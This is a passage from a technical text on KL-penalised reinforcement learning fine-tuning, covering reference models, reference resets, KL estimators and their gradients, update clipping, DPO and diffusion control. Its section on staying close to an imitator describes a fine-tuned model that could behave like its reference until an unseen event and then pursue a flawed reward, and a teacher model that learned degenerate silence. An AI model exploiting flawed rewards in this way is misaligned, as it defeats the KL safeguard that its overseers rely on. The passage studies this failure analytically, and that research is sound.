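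Reaching the frontier is also easier than reaching p*. Yang and colleagues show that if a model stays within the KL budget and its average reward is within ε of the best possible, then its divergence from p* is at most ε/β. This bound is small when β is large. But at β = 0.05, a model that misses the best reward by only 0.1 can still be 2 nats away from p*, so it may have dropped many of the outputs that p* would have kept.

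## Choosing the reference model

The target distribution p* is the reference model's distribution tilted by the reward, so two runs with the same reward and β have different targets if their reference models differ. Developers usually choose between the raw pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned copy of it, and a periodically updated copy of the model being trained.

For language models that answer requests, the usual choice is the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from written examples of good answers. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this model encodes fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. Suppose that a raw pretrained model follows a question with an answer only 1% of the time, and otherwise with more questions or unrelated text. A trained model that always answers then has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from this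 reference, even if its answers are no better. If the reference answers 95% of the time, the divergence from always answering is only 0.05 nats.

The raw model has the advantage of lacking the demonstrators' habits, which p* would otherwise preserve among equally rewarded answers. It is also the natural reference when there is no fine-tuned model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trains open base models by reinforcement learning with no supervised stage and keeps a KL penalty in the objective. Image generators already respond to prompts after pretraining, so the pretrained model is usually their reference.

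Some developers of reasoning models drop the penalty, arguing that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reply in *Scaling Up RL* that this advice often comes from runs on base models. They started instead with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning. Without a penalty, the entropy of its outputs fell sharply early in training, and a penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the fall. They don't report the same comparison for a base model, so their explanation of the disagreement is plausible but untested.

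### The error that comes with the reference

Tang's bound on the optimal model's distance from the training data uses total variation D, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

D(p*, p_data) ≤ D(p_ref, p_data) + ½ √( E_{x∼p_ref}[ exp(2r(x)/β) ] ).

The first term is the reference model's own error, which β cannot reduce. For a diffusion model, the learned score contributes at most ε√T/2 to it, where ε is the error in the score and T is the length of the process. A longer process raises that contribution but brings the sampler's starting noise closer to the true end of the forward process. (The bound is only an upper limit. A reward that happens to penalise the reference model's faults can bring p* closer to the data than the reference was.)

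The second term covers fine-tuning and grows as β falls. To derive it, Tang starts from

KL(p_ref‖p*) = log E_{p_ref}[exp(r/β)] − E_{p_ref}[r]/β,

which the paper labels as the reverse KL, a slip that does no harm because total variation is symmetric. For non-negative rewards, this divergence is at most half the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model. Pinsker's inequality, D ≤ √(KL/2), then gives

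D(p*, p_ref) ≤ ½ √( Var_{p_ref}(exp(r/β)) ).

In the last step Tang replaces the variance with the larger quantity E[exp(2r/β)], and this step spoils the bound at large β. As β grows, the variance vanishes, as it should when p* approaches the reference. The published term approaches ½ instead and can never be smaller. The two-answer example shows the difference:

| β | True distance between p* and p_ref | Variance form | Published term |
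|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 22 | 23 |

Anyone who wants a usable guarantee at large β should stop at the variance form. At small β neither form helps.

### Moving the reference weakens the penalty

Suppose developers train to the optimum with weight β, make the result the new reference, and train again with the same β. The first round gives p₁ ∝ p_ref exp(r/β). The second tilts p₁ by the same factor, so p₂ ∝ p_ref exp(2r/β). After k rounds,

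p_k(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp( k r(x)/β ).

This is exactly the optimum of a single run from the original reference with weight β/k.

In the Gaussian example with β = 1, each round raises the mean by 1, so the model after four rounds is N(4, 1). The KL from each round's own reference is 0.5 nats, which adds up to 2 nats over the four rounds, but the KL between the final model and the original is 4²/2 = 8 nats. Developers who move the reference should therefore also log the KL from the original model. To end where a single run with weight β would, they can use weight kβ in each of k rounds.

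If the rounds continue indefinitely, the penalty's effective weight falls to zero and the model ends up maximising reward alone. The penalty then limits only how far the model moves in each round, whereas a fixed reference also limits where training can end. Reinforcement learning has long used KL to limit the size of each update. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups together REPS, TRPO and PPO, algorithms that limit the divergence between successive policies to keep each improvement stable. This is known as a trust region.

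In practice, training runs often replace the reference before the policy reaches the optimum, and the penalty then weakens more slowly than β/k. For one 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL weight of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. GARDO, a reward-training method for image models, also updates its reference during training.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

These replacements are central to ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training on problems with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, summarises the reasoning: with a fixed reference, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore copies a recent snapshot of the model into the reference and clears the optimiser's state, the running averages it uses to scale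 its updates.

Liu and colleagues describe such a reset in detail. They trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight consecutive runs on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and, from the third run, instruction-following. Towards the end of the first run, scores on a set of competitive programming problems dropped sharply. The group reset the reference model and the optimiser and resumed with the same settings, and validation scores improved again. They made two more resets in the sixth and seventh runs, after gains had levelled off, and at the same stage doubled the number of answers sampled per problem.

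The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, since the original model had put its answers in the wrong tags even on easy problems. The gains also reflect the whole recipe, which changed the clipping rule, training data, reward and context length during training. Even the cleanest comparison, between the first and second runs, changed both the reference and the optimiser state. No experiment reset only the optimiser state, or kept the old reference and lowered β, which in theory would have had the same effect as resetting the reference.

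The proposed mechanism is also doubtful because the KL weight is so small. With β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the objective by 0.01, while a correct mathematics answer raises it by 1. If the penalty did dominate training, the cause was probably how the loss estimates and applies it, rather than the objective itself.

A reset also makes the model's current faults part of the new reference. During the third run, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping. If the group had reset the reference then, the KL penalty would have helped to preserve the repetition. Instead, they changed the reward to penalise answers that did not end properly. Their rewards came from programs that checked the answers, so weakening the KL penalty was less risky than it would be with a learned reward, where the reference is often the main protection against over-optimisation.

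### Over-confident references

The penalty can become enormous where the reference gives almost no probability to what the trained model does. This is harmful if the reference had no good grounds for ruling it out. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied the problem in simulated robots. Their reference was a neural network that learned from expert demonstrations to output a normal distribution over actions in each situation, with mean μ_ref and variance σ_ref². For a trained policy with mean μ and variance σ²,

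KL = log(σ_ref/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ_ref)² ) / (2σ_ref²) − ½.

If the means of the policy and the reference differ by 0.5, that difference alone adds 12.5 nats to the KL divergence when σ_ref² is 0.01, and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The gradient contains the term (a − μ_ref)/σ_ref² for an action a, so it also grows without limit as the reference's variance shrinks.

The group found that the reference's variance was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero in situations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it should be large. The penalty was therefore strongest where the reference's choice of action was least reliable.

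One experiment isolated the effect of the reference's variance by lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 while keeping the mean fixed at one that achieved 60% of optimal performance. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, unstable training and lower returns. Values below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

A second test used a simulated five-fingered hand that had to unlatch and open a door, with 25 demonstrations. All the references shared the same mean, and following that mean alone opened the door about 80% of the time. When the variances came from the usual neural-network methods, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. Success reached nearly 100% with variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. The neural-network variances already had a floor of about 0.01, which keeps the KL finite.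 A floor is not enough, because the policy still has to follow the reference's poor predictions in unfamiliar situations unless the variance rises there.

The Gaussian process was slower, taking 47 seconds per training epoch against 12 on one task with 15,000 data points, and it is not a practical replacement for a language model. The problem is milder in text, because a token's penalty grows only logarithmically as the token becomes less probable under the reference. A token to which the reference gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 23 nats to the KL term. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 2.3, which outweighs a reward of 2 but does not cause numerical overflow.

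### Bad outputs that survive the tilt

A reference can also be too permissive. If a bad output's reward is lower than a good output's by g, the tilt divides the bad output's odds relative to the good one by exp(g/β). That factor is finite, so p* can still produce every output that the reference can. An ordinary language model gives every token some positive probability, so it rules out no text. Reducing the odds a million-fold takes a reward gap of 13.8β. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion queries would still produce about a thousand failures. Zhao and colleagues point out that even failures this rare matter for a system that may handle billions of queries.

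Their two larger experiments show how β affects the share of bad outputs in p*. With a 135-million-parameter model, they used β = 0.2 and counted an output as bad if its reward was below −5. The tilt multiplies the odds of an output with reward −5 against one with reward 3 by e⁻⁴⁰, so p* contains practically no bad outputs. Any that the trained model still produces are there because training fell short of p*. With a one-billion-parameter model, they used β = 2 and a threshold of −7. The tilt then multiplies the odds of an output with reward −7 against one with reward 5 by about 1/400, so p* itself retains some bad outputs because of the KL penalty.

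The method that reduced swearing in their two-token test trains a second model to find outputs that are both likely under the current model and low in reward, then directly lowers the probability of those outputs. On held-out prompts, this gave a better trade-off between average regularised reward and the rate of bad outputs than standard reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, the advantage appeared where that rate was already low. The second model roughly doubles the computation, so the group gave its method half as many updates for a fair comparison. With weaker penalties, where training was still far from convergence, the method did worse than standard training with the full number of updates.

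The extra loss changes the objective, so the optimum is no longer p*. The evaluation used the same reward model as training to identify bad outputs, so harmful text that the model scores highly would count as a success.

### Staying close to an imitator

Rudner's group wanted the reference to be uncertain away from its data so that the robot could explore there. That suits a task whose reward reliably reflects whether the door is open. If the reward is flawed, the same freedom lets the policy exploit the flaw. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that, because of this freedom, staying close to a learned imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person it imitates.

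Their argument begins with the direction of the KL. Suppose a trusted person never does X, but a model trained to imitate that person cannot rule X out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. Imitation training controls KL(person‖imitator), which here is only 0.005 nats. A fine-tuned model with the same distribution as the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes does X. Tang's bound could add the reference's error to the fine-tuned model's departure from the reference because total variation obeys the triangle inequality, which KL does not.

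Total variation would be a worse penalty than KL, however. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more probable, even when the reference is the trusted person. A finite KL from the person at least excludes everything the person never does.

The fine-tuned model could do X all the time with a KL divergence of log 200 ≈ 5.3 nats from the reference. In general, a model can always behave in a way that the reference does with probability P at a KL divergence of −log P, so a limit of 20 nats allows anything that the reference does more than about twice in a billion samples. Whether the limit rules out behaviour that the person would never show therefore depends on how much probability a good imitator gives that behaviour.

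The main theorem answers this for an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which combines every computable way of predicting the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any program that fits the person's record so far, a second program can behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and pursue the reward from then on. Both fit the record equally well, so if the second is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. A fine-tuned model can therefore switch to near-maximal reward after the event while adding at most Δ log 2 nats of KL divergence from the imitator.

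The extra code has to specify the reward, the event and a way of planning, all of which can be short. More demonstrations hardly help, because as their number increases, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How worrying this is depends on Δ. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the switch could add 693 nats to the KL, far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler's group allowed for one continuation. The theorem therefore does not show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe for a single short answer. But the KL in the theorem is summed over the system's whole lifetime, and 70 answers at 10 nats each would total about 700 nats. The argument is therefore stronger for an agent that acts over a long period than for a model that writes one summary at a time.

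Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and built the network so that its total KL from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL. With 10 nats, the teacher also tended towards silence, but less reliably.

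When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the teacher trained with a KL budget of 10 nats 84.7% of the time, and to the one trained with 20 nats 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the KL per token was lower, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. A low KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well over long outputs.

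The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so they infer that the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from human behaviour. This inference relies on a guess about the data, and it is rough for the 10-nat teachers, which did not always stay silent. The researchers also concede that the experiment does not test the whole theorem. Silence was simple and scored well, but its simplicity did not come from maximising the reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment does show a model moving from its reference behaviour towards a simple, unhelpful pattern within a moderate KL budget.

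Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model in a set of plausible models of the person assigns. If one model gives an action a probability of 0.5% and another gives it zero, the reference gives it zero. As long as the set contains the true model of the person, the reference never gives an action more probability than the person would. The KL from the reference is therefore at least as large as the KL from the person, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second.

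These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system has to ask a human for help. These requests become rarer over time, but the exact method is impossible to compute, and the researchers could not test it. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

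## Estimating and applying the penalty in language models

Developers can only estimate a language model's KL divergence from sampled texts. For each text, the log-ratio of the two probabilities is a sum over its tokens:

log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) = Σₜ log( p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

To estimate the KL penalty, practitioners sample texts from the trained model, run the reference model over them, add up the per-token terms in each text and average the totals. They can reduce some of the noise by averaging over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token, but the text before each position must still be sampled.

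### K1 and K3

For a token that the model has drawn, let ρ = p_ref/p be the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's. Training code mostly uses one of three estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post:

K1 = −log ρ, K2 = ½(log ρ)², K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

In the earlier example, the reference gives A 90% of the time and the trained model splits evenly between the answers. Here, each answer is one token.

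| Token drawn | p | p_ref | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The exact KL is 0.51 nats, so K1 and K3 are unbiased and K2 is not. The extra term in K3, ρ − 1, averages zero because Σ p · (p_ref/p) = Σ p_ref = 1. It is there to cancel noise, and here it cuts the standard deviation from 1.10 to 0.30. K3 is also never negative. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these two properties as the reasons why GRPO uses K3. (GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average.)

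K3 can be noisier than K1. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, then ρ = 500. On the rare occasions when the model draws that token, K3 is about 493 and K1 is about −6.2.

### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL with respect to the network's weights, and an unbiased estimate of the KL does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. Let k(x) be any of the estimators. Changing the weights changes both how often the model writes x and the value of k(x). Applying the product rule to Σₓ p(x) k(x), with ∇p = p ∇log p, gives one term for each effect:

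∇E[k] = E[k ∇log p] + E[∇k].

Developers either subtract βk from the reward or add it to the loss, where k is the KL estimator. If βk is in the reward, the algorithm treats k as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the E[k ∇log p] term. If βk is in the loss, the software differentiates k itself but cannot differentiate through the random draw of tokens, so the gradient includes only the E[∇k] term.

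K1 equals log p − log p_ref, and the reference is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇log p. In the loss, its expected gradient is

E[∇K1] = Σₓ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σₓ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σₓ p(x) = ∇1 = 0.

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β, because its expected gradient, E[∇log p], is zero. For the same reason, E[K1 ∇log p] is the entire gradient of the KL, so putting K1 in the reward is correct.

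The gradient of K3 is (1 − ρ) ∇log p. Its expected value in the loss is −Σ p_ref ∇log p, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(p_ref‖p). In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Yunhao Tang (not the Tang of the diffusion paper) and Munos (2025) point out that using this gradient changes the optimum from p* to β p_ref(x)/(λ − r(x)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-answer example, the probability of B under the new optimum is 32% at β = 1 and 82% at β = 0.2, compared with 23% and 94% under p*.

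Using K3 in the reward is worse. Its expected gradient is that of KL(p‖p_ref) − KL(p_ref‖p), so training is rewarded for increasing the forward KL, KL(p_ref‖p), which has no upper limit. For example, K3 subtracts 493β from the reward of the token with probability 0.001 under p and 0.5 under p_ref, which makes the token even rarer. K1 would add 6.2β to its reward and make it more common.

K2, by contrast, has a biased value but the correct gradient, because ∇K2 = log(p/p_ref) ∇log p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators in the loss of a language model that generates text by denoising. With K1, the estimated KL dropped sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably, while with K2 both stayed smooth.

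Even K2 gives only part of the gradient when the code applies it one token at a time, because an early token also affects which tokens follow and how far they depart from the reference. The full gradient multiplies ∇log p for each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. Putting K1 in the reward produces this sum automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the text and each token receives its own KL penalty. Suppose a three-token reply scores 1, β is 0.1, and the K1 values are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The total reward, after penalties, is 0.87 from the first token onwards, 0.88 from the second and 0.90 from the third.

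### Which combinations train stably

Shah and colleagues tried K1 and K3 in both places. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training problems in the competition mathematics dataset MATH, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was on-policy, meaning every update used fresh answers from the current model.

| Estimator and place | What its expected gradient penalises | Training |
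|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Where training with K1 in the loss was stable, accuracy was close to that of training with no penalty, as expected from K1's zero average gradient. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and figure caption conflict on whether it was stable at the values in between. The researchers suspect that noise added by the K1 term caused the instability. That noise grows with β, yet Llama was unstable at 0.05 and stable at 0.1, which suggests that chance also contributed.

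They then compared the two stable combinations on two mathematics tests, MATH500 and MATH², and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which lie outside the training domain. K1 in the reward did better on all of them. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain in accuracy was 6.2% in mathematics and 19.1% in the sciences. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). The correct gradient helped both models, but it did not consistently help more outside the training domain.

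These gains are also hard to interpret because the comparison holds β fixed. A smaller β gave higher accuracy with both combinations, so an estimator that restrained the model less at the same β would score higher even if it gained no more accuracy per nat of KL. Tang and Munos instead plotted reward against KL for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same problems with β = 0.001. Using K3 in the loss produced much the same curve as using the correct gradient. They suggest that this is because forward and reverse KL nearly coincide when the model stays close to its reference.

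The choice matters more when the policy is far from the reference. In another experiment, Tang and Munos dropped the reward and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, because the two terms add up to it. Shah's group tested this with Qwen at β = 0.1. K3 in both places did best on the science questions, K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and both beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward is the simpler choice, and its settings in the VeRL training library are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`.

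### Samples from an older model

Large training runs are rarely on-policy. They generate a large batch of answers and make several updates from it, so the later updates use answers sampled from an older copy of the model, p_old. GRPO's K3 term then averages over tokens from p_old instead of the current model, p. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by multiplying K3 by the importance weight w = p/p_old for each token.

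The weight corrects the average, because a token that the current model produces twice as often as the old one now counts double. It also corrects the gradient, because the software differentiates w along with K3:

∇(w K3) = w K3 ∇log p + w (1 − ρ) ∇log p = w log(p/p_ref) ∇log p.

The terms in ρ cancel, leaving the gradient of the reverse KL. They cancel even on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. For the token with probabilities 0.001 and 0.5, plain K3 in the loss multiplies ∇log p by −499, while the corrected version multiplies it by −6.2w. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, adopts the same correction. According to the report, the unbounded multipliers of plain K3 cause noisy updates that degrade the model's samples and destabilise training.

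The correction is exact only for the token-level KL. Correcting for a whole text requires multiplying the weights of all its tokens, and Shah and colleagues note that this product is very noisy for long texts. For example, a weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their method and reached 52% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, at the best checkpoint. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, reached 47%, and GRPO reached 41%. The test has 30 problems, so the lead over DAPO is about one and a half problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weight, because the method has its own clipping rule and penalises the model for moving away from a regularly updated copy of itself.

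Shah's group tested much staler samples by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and answer generation that lagged well behind the updates. None of the four combinations gives an unbiased sequence-level gradient here, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable. Training was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss, and with K3 in the reward.

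### Limits on each update

The ratio w also appears in a part of the algorithm that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. For each token, PPO maximises

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the advantage A measures how much better the answer scored than expected, and "clip" forces w into the stated range. If A is positive, training raises the token's probability until w reaches 1 + ε, and beyond that the gradient is zero. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) identifies two purposes for clipping. It discourages large moves away from p_old, and it avoids samples whose large weights would make the gradient noisy.

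Clipping limits the distance from p_old, which training replaces with every new batch, whereas the reference penalty limits the distance from p_ref, which usually stays fixed. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch can go from one in a million to one in two in 72 batches without leaving a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. By then, K1 relative to the reference is 13 nats, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 1.3 from the reward each time the token is used.

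Papers use KL to limit different things. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026), for example, uses K3 to limit each update and proves that this is equivalent to clipping the ratio with a particular pair of bounds.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, p/p_old, is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A token that goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, though its probability has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 loses 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still inside the usual clipping range. An earlier method, DPPO, therefore limits the absolute change |p − p_old| to a threshold δ, and discards the gradient of any token that is past the threshold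 and moving further from p_old.

Their own method, DRPO, replaces this cut-off with a smooth penalty. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token, wA ∇log p, by

1 − sign( A(w − 1) ) · |p − p_old| / δ.

When the reward pushes a token's probability further from p_old, the multiplier shrinks as the gap grows. It reaches zero when the gap is δ and turns negative beyond that, which pulls the probability back. When the reward pushes the probability towards p_old, the multiplier is above 1, so the probability returns faster.

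On mathematics problems, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings, which covered four models and several levels of numerical precision. GRPO often collapsed at low precision. Training with no limit on updates sometimes worked well, but performance fell in three of the six settings, in one case from 25% to 17%. Applying the smooth penalty only beyond DPPO's threshold worked about as well as full DRPO, so most of the benefit seems to come from pulling back tokens that have passed the threshold.

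The paper reports a puzzling "regularization threshold" of 12.5 for DRPO. If this is δ, no token can reach the threshold, because a probability cannot change by more than 1, and the multiplier always stays between 0.92 and 1.08. Anyone reproducing the results should check how the released code defines the threshold.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also limits updates at the level of whole answers. It ignores answers that scored below their group's average if the current model has become much less likely to write them. In the reported experiments, this stabilised some training runs that were otherwise unstable.

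### Training without a reference penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models keep the limit on updates but drop the reference penalty. *DAPO* (2025) and *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* both omit it from their standard method, for the usual reason that training for long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point. A strong penalty would therefore be harmful, but a weak one might still be useful.

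DAPO's rule-based reward is a better justification for dropping the penalty. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, so there is no learned reward model whose errors training could exploit. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory and run it on every answer.

Shah's results support dropping the penalty when training is on-policy and a program checks the answers. Smaller values of β gave higher accuracy on MATH, and training with no penalty did best on a task where the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs. The Countdown results support keeping the penalty when samples are stale. *Scaling Up RL* also found a small penalty (β = 0.0001) useful for a model that could already reason.

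Two papers on models that take images as well as text report benefits from the penalty. In *APO* (2025), the model trained without it scored higher at most checkpoints on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, but its score later declined while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to less forgetting. A developer who stopped training early and looked only at the reasoning score would have picked the unpenalised model despite its weaker results on general benchmarks.

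*SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to reason about the positions of objects. With β = 0.01, the model averaged 73.7% on CV-Bench, a test of visual perception. Removing the penalty lowered the score noticeably, especially on questions about three-dimensional scenes. This result comes from one small model at one value of β, so it does not show how general the benefit is.

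How the KL penalty is used depends mainly on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with later updates, describes a KL penalty towards a reference model as the most popular form of regularisation in preference training as of 2026. There is no such consensus for problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. Its main training stage mixes reasoning problems, scored by rules, with general requests, scored by a reward model. A β low enough for mathematics could leave too little protection against errors in the reward model, so there is good reason to set β separately for each domain in a mixed run.

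### Direct preference optimisation

Developers who have preference data can avoid both sampling and KL estimation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the tilted distribution to eliminate the reward model. For a prompt x and an answer y, taking logarithms of that formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

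Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The preference model from the summarisation work depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The probability that a labeller prefers answer y₊ to answer y₋ becomes

σ( β log( p*(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( p*(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x) ) ).

DPO puts the trained model p in place of p* and adjusts it to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises

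−log σ( β log( p(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( p(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x) ) ).

As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, this is a supervised loss on the model's log-probabilities. The data are fixed pairs of answers, and the model generates no text during training. If there are enough comparisons to determine every difference in reward, and the network is flexible enough to represent p*, then p* minimises this loss, just as it maximises the reinforcement learning objective.

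In DPO, β sets how much the model must change to fit a preference of a given strength. If labellers choose y₊ 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2, and at the optimum the log-odds between the two answers differ from the reference model's by 2/β. This difference is 2 nats at β = 1 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. As in the original objective, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

The loss, however, never measures the KL on the model's own outputs. It depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided that the probability of y₋ falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may not appear in the data.

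β also loses its hold when the recorded preferences are unanimous. If every recorded choice favours y₊, as is bound to happen with one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, and no finite gap is optimal at any β. In that case, only stopping the training or the limits of the network keep the model near its reference. Chi-squared preference optimisation changes the form of the penalty to reduce the resulting over-optimisation.

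## Diffusion and flow models as controlled random processes

Since computing the log-probability of a finished image takes too much computation, developers can penalise each sampling step instead. Fine-tuning then becomes an old problem in control theory, in which a controller steers a random process towards a goal and incurs a penalty for every push. The solution is the tilted distribution p* only if training also handles the starting noise correctly, which the simplest formulation does not.

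### Drift, noise and control

Here time runs in the direction of sampling, so X₀ is the starting noise and X₁ the finished sample. (The flow-matching recipe in the introduction put the clean image at t = 0.) The sampler follows a stochastic differential equation:

dX_t = b(X_t, t) dt + σ(t) dB_t.

Over a short time h, the sample moves by a deterministic amount b·h, called the drift, plus a fresh random displacement from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²h in each coordinate. B is Brownian motion, the running total of these displacements when σ = 1.

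A flow model has σ = 0, and its drift is the velocity v that the network learned. One can add noise without changing the distribution of X_t at any time, provided that the drift becomes

b(x, t) = v(x, t) + ½ σ(t)² s(x, t),

where s is the score, the gradient of the log-density of X_t. The noise spreads the samples out, and the extra drift pushes them back towards denser regions at the rate that compensates. If training mixed image and noise in proportions t and 1 − t, the score is (t v − x)/(1 − t), so the velocity network already supplies it.

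Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) use this relation in *Adjoint Matching* to treat diffusion and flow models as one family of samplers in which σ can be chosen freely. They assume the network is perfectly pretrained. When it is not, the compensation is inexact, so the distribution of finished samples, and therefore p_ref, depends somewhat on σ.

Fine-tuning adds a control u to the drift:

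dX_t = [ b(X_t, t) + u(X_t, t) ] dt + σ(t) dB_t.

In practice, u is the difference between the drifts computed from the fine-tuned and reference networks. The noise level has to stay the same during training. The squared displacements along a path add up to the integral of σ², so a single path is enough to determine σ, and two processes with different noise levels therefore have infinite KL divergence.

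### The KL cost of a control

Path KL is the divergence between whole sampling trajectories. To compute it, start with one short step from a point x. The reference sampler draws the next point from a normal distribution with mean x + bh and variance σ²h. The controlled sampler uses the mean x + (b + u)h and the same variance. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

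|uh|² / (2σ²h) = |u|² h / (2σ²).

The KL of a whole path is the sum of these terms, averaged over controlled paths, plus the KL between the starting distributions. Write ν for the controlled sampler's starting distribution and ν_ref for the reference sampler's. As h shrinks to zero, the sum becomes an integral:

path KL = KL(ν‖ν_ref) + E[ ∫₀¹ |u|²/(2σ²) dt ].

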